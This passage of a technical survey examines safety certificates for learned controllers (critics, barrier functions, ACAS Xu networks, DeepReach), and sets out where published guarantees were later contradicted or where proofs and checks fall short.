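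*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) uses a critic instead of simulation to help decide at each step whether a learned policy or a fallback controller acts. This takes a single evaluation of the critic network. The fallback controller must already be proven to bring the system to a goal and keep it there. Under the paper's assumptions, the combination inherits this property even if the critic is inaccurate. But the guarantee covers only reaching the goal, and the method does not prevent collisions or other violations on the way.

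### Starting from an estimated state

Every simulation starts from the robot's estimate of its own state. The walking robots' policies were trained with the true state from the simulator, but on the hardware they used estimates from motion sensors and joint encoders. Nguyen and colleagues suggest covering moderate errors by enlarging the failure set and the disturbance limit. Their safety margin already counts a torso corner below 10 centimetres or a knee below 5 centimetres as a failure. These thresholds help with small errors in height, but an error in the initial speed or tilt can grow during three seconds of simulation.

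A tube that starts from a ball of possible states, as in the drone race, covers such errors directly. A larger ball widens the tube, so the filter intervenes more often.

Sensing errors need a separate safety margin. Kim and colleagues assume that the robot's map of safe space already includes a sufficient one, and they leave the design of such a map to other work. If the sensors miss a person, the simulated robot can pass through that person and the run can still count as safe.

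## Published safety claims that later checks contradicted

Researchers have seldom tested each other's safety critics, so few outright refutations have been published. In the two clearest cases, both discussed earlier, Yang and colleagues found false successes in an older robot-dog critic, and Fontanari and colleagues found them in a retrained drone-race critic.

System size explains part of the gap. Yang and colleagues' solver handled at most six state variables. The survey by Ganai and colleagues lists seven methods that learn reachability values without a model of the dynamics, and only the 2021 reach-avoid method stayed within that size, with six variables in its largest example. The largest examples for the other methods had between 17 and 112 variables or used camera images. The better-documented contradictions concern methods closely related to safety critics.

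### A barrier function that drones left

A learned *barrier function* is meant to guarantee much the same thing as a critic. It must be non-negative at every permitted starting state, negative at every failure, and never go from non-negative to negative under the learned policy. In *SABLAS*, Qin, Sun and Fan (2022) trained a barrier function together with a policy for systems with unknown dynamics. They wrote that "the safety certificates hold on the black-box system" and reported "nearly 100% safety". The evidence was 50 random runs per method on two simulated tasks, a delivery drone among 1,024 other drones and a ship among 32 other ships.

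Qin and colleagues also proved that, as the time step shrinks, their training loss approaches the one they could have computed with known dynamics. The theorem doesn't show that training brings this loss to zero, or that a zero loss on the samples rules out violations elsewhere. In their discussion of limitations, they concede that violations may still occur after a perfect training result, because finitely many samples cannot cover a continuous state space.

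Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, tested policies and barrier functions trained with this method. They recorded the drone's state every tenth of a second for two minutes and checked the barrier conditions during that time. They then retrained the networks on the violations they found. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

| Drone controller | Time outside the failure set | Time with a non-negative barrier value | Time the limit on the barrier's fall held |
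|---|---|---|---|
| As first trained | 94.0% | 87.0% | 45.4% |
| Retrained on failure states only | 96.6% | – | – |
| Retrained on violations of the barrier conditions | 99.1% | 100% | 90.7% |

The first controller spent about seven seconds of each two-minute run in collision. The 45 percent figure is the weakest evidence, though it looks worst, because it depends on the limit Yu and colleagues chose for how fast the barrier value may fall, and the theory allows other limits. The 87 percent figure does not depend on that choice. With a valid certificate, the drone's value would start non-negative and stay non-negative for the whole run.

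It is less certain that the test contradicts the original safety figure. Qin and colleagues reported a *relative* safety rate, the share of a reference controller's unsafe time that the new policy eliminates. A policy that is unsafe 6 percent of the time cannot score above 94 percent on this measure, and it scores only 70 percent if the reference controller is unsafe 20 percent of the time. These scores are hard to reconcile with the published rate of nearly 100 percent. But Yu and colleagues describe the drone policy as initialised with 10,000 state samples, and the original training used a million, so the retested networks may have been weaker than the published ones.

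The safety claim for the ship held up, since the policy was safe almost 100 percent of the time. But the barrier function often violated its own conditions, so it did not certify that safety. Retraining the barrier function alone made these violations much rarer. Yu and colleagues too checked only the states that the runs visited, so they give no guarantee for the repaired networks either.

### Collisions that random simulations rarely find

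ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers used dynamic programming to score five pieces of advice (turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or do nothing) at 120 million grid points. The table of scores was too large for certified aircraft computers, so Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in a thousandth of the space (*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2018). The aircraft follows the advice with the highest score, as a policy without a separate actor takes the action with the highest Q. The scores also penalise unnecessary alerts, so their sign does not separate safe states from unsafe ones.

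Julian and colleagues concluded that the networks could replace the table "without degrading performance". In 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 0.01451 percent with the networks and 0.01472 percent with the table. They added that simulations cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, searched for collisions under much easier conditions. Their sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed all advice immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from the collisions:

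1. Divide all near-collision states into about 1.27 million cells.
2. For each cell, compute the states one second earlier from which the networks' advice would have led there.
3. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are so far apart that the system is not yet active.
4. If the search reaches such a starting state, replay the encounter from there with the original networks.

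The search rounds the networks' inputs to a grid to keep the number of network evaluations finite. The replay in the last step doesn't round them, so a collision there is a real counterexample in the simulation.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of a faster intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into the intruder's path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the networks' input a likely cause.

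In 150 million random encounters under the same easy conditions, with both aircraft at the same altitude, about one in 88,000 ended in a near-collision. In another 150 million, with the aircraft changing relative altitude, the rate was about one in 21 million. The near-collisions found by random testing gave a misleading picture of when the system is dangerous. At equal altitude, all of them involved an aircraft flying slower than 453 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

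These counterexamples rule out sensor noise as the only cause of failure. They do not refute the original comparison with the table, because Julian and colleagues never claimed that there would be no collisions, and the table might fail in the same encounters. Bak and Tran also tested different networks, with 50 units per layer rather than the 45 in the 2018 paper.

Researchers in network verification had already studied these networks intensively, but they mostly checked one output at a time. A typical property required the networks to command a turn whenever an intruder was straight ahead and approaching. A network can satisfy this property and still steer the aircraft into a collision, because the property does not cover the aircraft's motion after the turn.

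### Proofs for rounded inputs and known obstacles

The backward search can also prove safety. For aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran checked 3.7 million cells in 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. The proof covers a controller that rounds its inputs before passing them to the networks, and Bak and Tran point out that the original controller could still be unsafe. An engineer could make the proof apply to the original controller by adding the same rounding to the aircraft's software.

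A second gap would remain, because the proof checks for collisions only once per second. The near-collision zone is a circle 1,000 feet across. If two aircraft each fly head-on at 1,200 feet per second, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 feet in that second, so they could enter and leave the zone between checks.

Another team had earlier proved a simpler version of the system safe, with smaller networks and fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second. Bak and Tran's results agreed with that proof. They applied their method to the larger networks at the same two speeds and proved all 38,400 cells safe in about a minute, again with rounded inputs. They found the collisions when they let the speeds vary.

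A correct proof can also become outdated after deployment, because a new obstacle inside the certified set immediately invalidates the certificate. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that changes the certificate only around the obstacle. If that is not enough, the method also adjusts the policy, and as a last resort it retrains both locally.

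### Aircraft that meet head-on

DeepReach, which fits a network to the reachability equation, has had more outside scrutiny than any critic trained by reinforcement learning. Hofgard (2024), in *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, compared a published DeepReach network for two aircraft, one trying to hit the other, with the known solution. In a three-variable example, earlier work had found the learned set close to the true one after 100,000 training passes. Hofgard's plots show a clear mismatch when the aircraft face each other, which is when they approach each other fastest.

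The original loss averages the error over sampled states, so a large error at one heading hardly affects it. Hofgard continued training with a loss that uses only the largest error in each sample of 65,000 points. The original training took 16 hours, and a thousand passes with the new loss took about five minutes and brought the learned set visibly closer to the true one. The comparison relies on plots and does not count the states that the network wrongly rated as safe. Lin and Bansal had already warned that DeepReach's solutions may be unsafe without correction, and their later example of a rocket with no-go zones confirmed this.

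Hofgard also proves that if the largest error in the equation goes to zero over a sequence of networks, the networks converge to the true value everywhere in a bounded region. Because this result concerns only the limit, it gives no error bound for a particular network whose loss has stopped at, say, 0.01. The solver method in the braking example does give such a bound. The theorem also assumes that the true value function has no kinks. The aircraft example breaks this assumption because its margin is the distance between the aircraft minus a constant, and distance has a sharp point where the two positions coincide.

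### Convergence claims and trained networks

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Estimation in Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis by Ganai (2024), overstates what learned reachability values guarantee when it lists "the ability to guarantee convergence to a valid solution" as one of their benefits. The survey by Ganai and colleagues, based partly on the same material, repeats the sentence but also states that researchers must still verify whether the solutions from reinforcement learning are valid. The two statements are compatible only if the first refers to the idealised algorithm in the convergence theorems and the second to trained networks.

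The thesis also shows that the 2023 likelihood method's estimates of the safe set got worse when its learning rates violated the order that its convergence proof requires. The 2022 method's guarantee covers only starts inside the safe set, so the method's failure with the double integrator does not contradict it.

In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) state more clearly when their guarantee holds. Their critic uses an ordinary sum of discounted rewards. Each safe step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and entering the failure set at time t gives a penalty of 1/(γ^t(1−γ)), which grows with t to cancel the discounting. They prove that a filter with the exact Q-values keeps the system in the safe set, and they state that the filter loses this guarantee when the learned values are not optimal.

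The published proof wrongly assumes that an action leading to a state where failure is inevitable earns a negative reward immediately. Under the paper's definition, the reward stays positive until the failure itself. The conclusion still holds for any failure within the episode. Suppose the filter evaluates an action at time t. The later penalty, discounted back to t, is 1/(γ^t(1−γ)), which is at least 1/(1−γ). The rewards collected before the failure add up to less than 1/(1−γ), so the action has a negative value and the filter rejects it.

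The growing penalty removes the optimism that discounting causes on the trolley's track, but it makes the function harder to learn. With γ = 0.99, a failure after 1,000 steps carries a penalty of about 2.3 million, while the reward for a safe step is at most 1. Sue and colleagues compensate for learning errors by raising the filter's threshold by hand.

### A set that leaks at its corners

Applying a correct theorem to the wrong kind of function can produce a false certificate. For a smooth barrier function, it is enough to check that at every point on the boundary of the set, some control keeps the function from falling. Many learned barrier functions are not smooth, because their networks consist of flat pieces joined at kinks.

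*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two state variables, x₁ and x₂. x₁ changes at the rate x₁ + u, where the control u can take any value, and x₂ changes at the rate −x₁ + 5x₂. The candidate set is the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1, which a network with four units can represent exactly. On each of the diamond's four sides, some u keeps the system from leaving, so the test for smooth functions finds no violation.

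At the top corner, x₂ rises at a rate of 5 whatever u is. Just to the right of the corner, the system stays inside the diamond only if u is below about −5, and just to the left only if u is above about +5, so no value of u satisfies both conditions. Even far from the corner, if x₂ is above 0.2, it keeps rising until the system leaves the diamond, and if x₂ is below −0.2, it keeps falling until the system leaves. These two regions make up 64 percent of the diamond's area. A random sample of boundary points would almost certainly miss the corners, which are single points.

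*SEEV* (2024) therefore distinguishes three kinds of counterexample: a failure state inside the accepted set, a violation on a flat piece of the boundary, and a violation at a kink. Kinks don't affect the sign conditions in the braking example because those conditions compare the values of successive states, not slopes.

Published corrections of theorems about learned reachable sets are also rare. In one, Dietrich and colleagues repaired Lin and Bansal's conformal argument, and the original sample-based certificates remained valid.

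### When the check is at fault

Sometimes "verified" refers only to a condition that is easy to guarantee. A *Lyapunov function* certifies stability much as a barrier function certifies safety. It is positive everywhere except at the resting point and falls along every trajectory. According to *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024), a 2023 method used a verifier only to prove that the function is positive. A designer can ensure this through the network's structure. The verifier did not check that the function always falls, which is harder to prove. Another method did address verification but relied on a Lipschitz constant that nobody had calculated in practice.

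Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, found that training can bypass a check. The condition on the barrier's rate of change applies where the function is zero. Random samples almost never land exactly there, so the program tests samples in a narrow belt where the function is close to zero. In their experiments, training sometimes reduced the loss by moving this belt to where there were no samples, so the measured violation was zero only because nothing had been tested. They changed the loss to reward samples that lie in the belt and meet the condition, and used a solver for the final check.

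They also warn that older methods for polynomial barrier functions rely on numerical optimisation, whose rounding errors can produce an invalid certificate. Bak and Tran cite work in which rounding errors also made the proofs of neural network verification software unreliable.

### Certificates that passed

Zhang and colleagues developed a check that covers both flat pieces and kinks, and applied it to barrier functions they had trained with earlier methods. The fully trained networks passed on every system with a reported result, including an aircraft avoiding a tree trunk and a six-variable model of one spacecraft approaching another. Two networks, which they had stopped training early, after three and five training passes, failed because their accepted sets overlapped the failure region. The check took almost four hours for the largest spacecraft network, which had three layers of 32 units.

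An older solver had rejected one of the aircraft certificates. At the state it gave as a counterexample, the barrier value was just above zero and would have risen slightly without steering, but the task controller's steering made it fall quickly. The certificate was valid, but the solver had tested it together with this controller. With a safety filter that overrides such steering, the certificate guarantees safety in the model.

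If a check can only prove certificates valid, a failed check doesn't show whether the certificate is invalid. The exact conditions from Zhang and colleagues, and a later one in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025), can also prove a certificate invalid, because every valid certificate must satisfy them. Zhang and colleagues trained their test networks themselves, so their results support the earlier training methods but do not confirm any previously published certificate.
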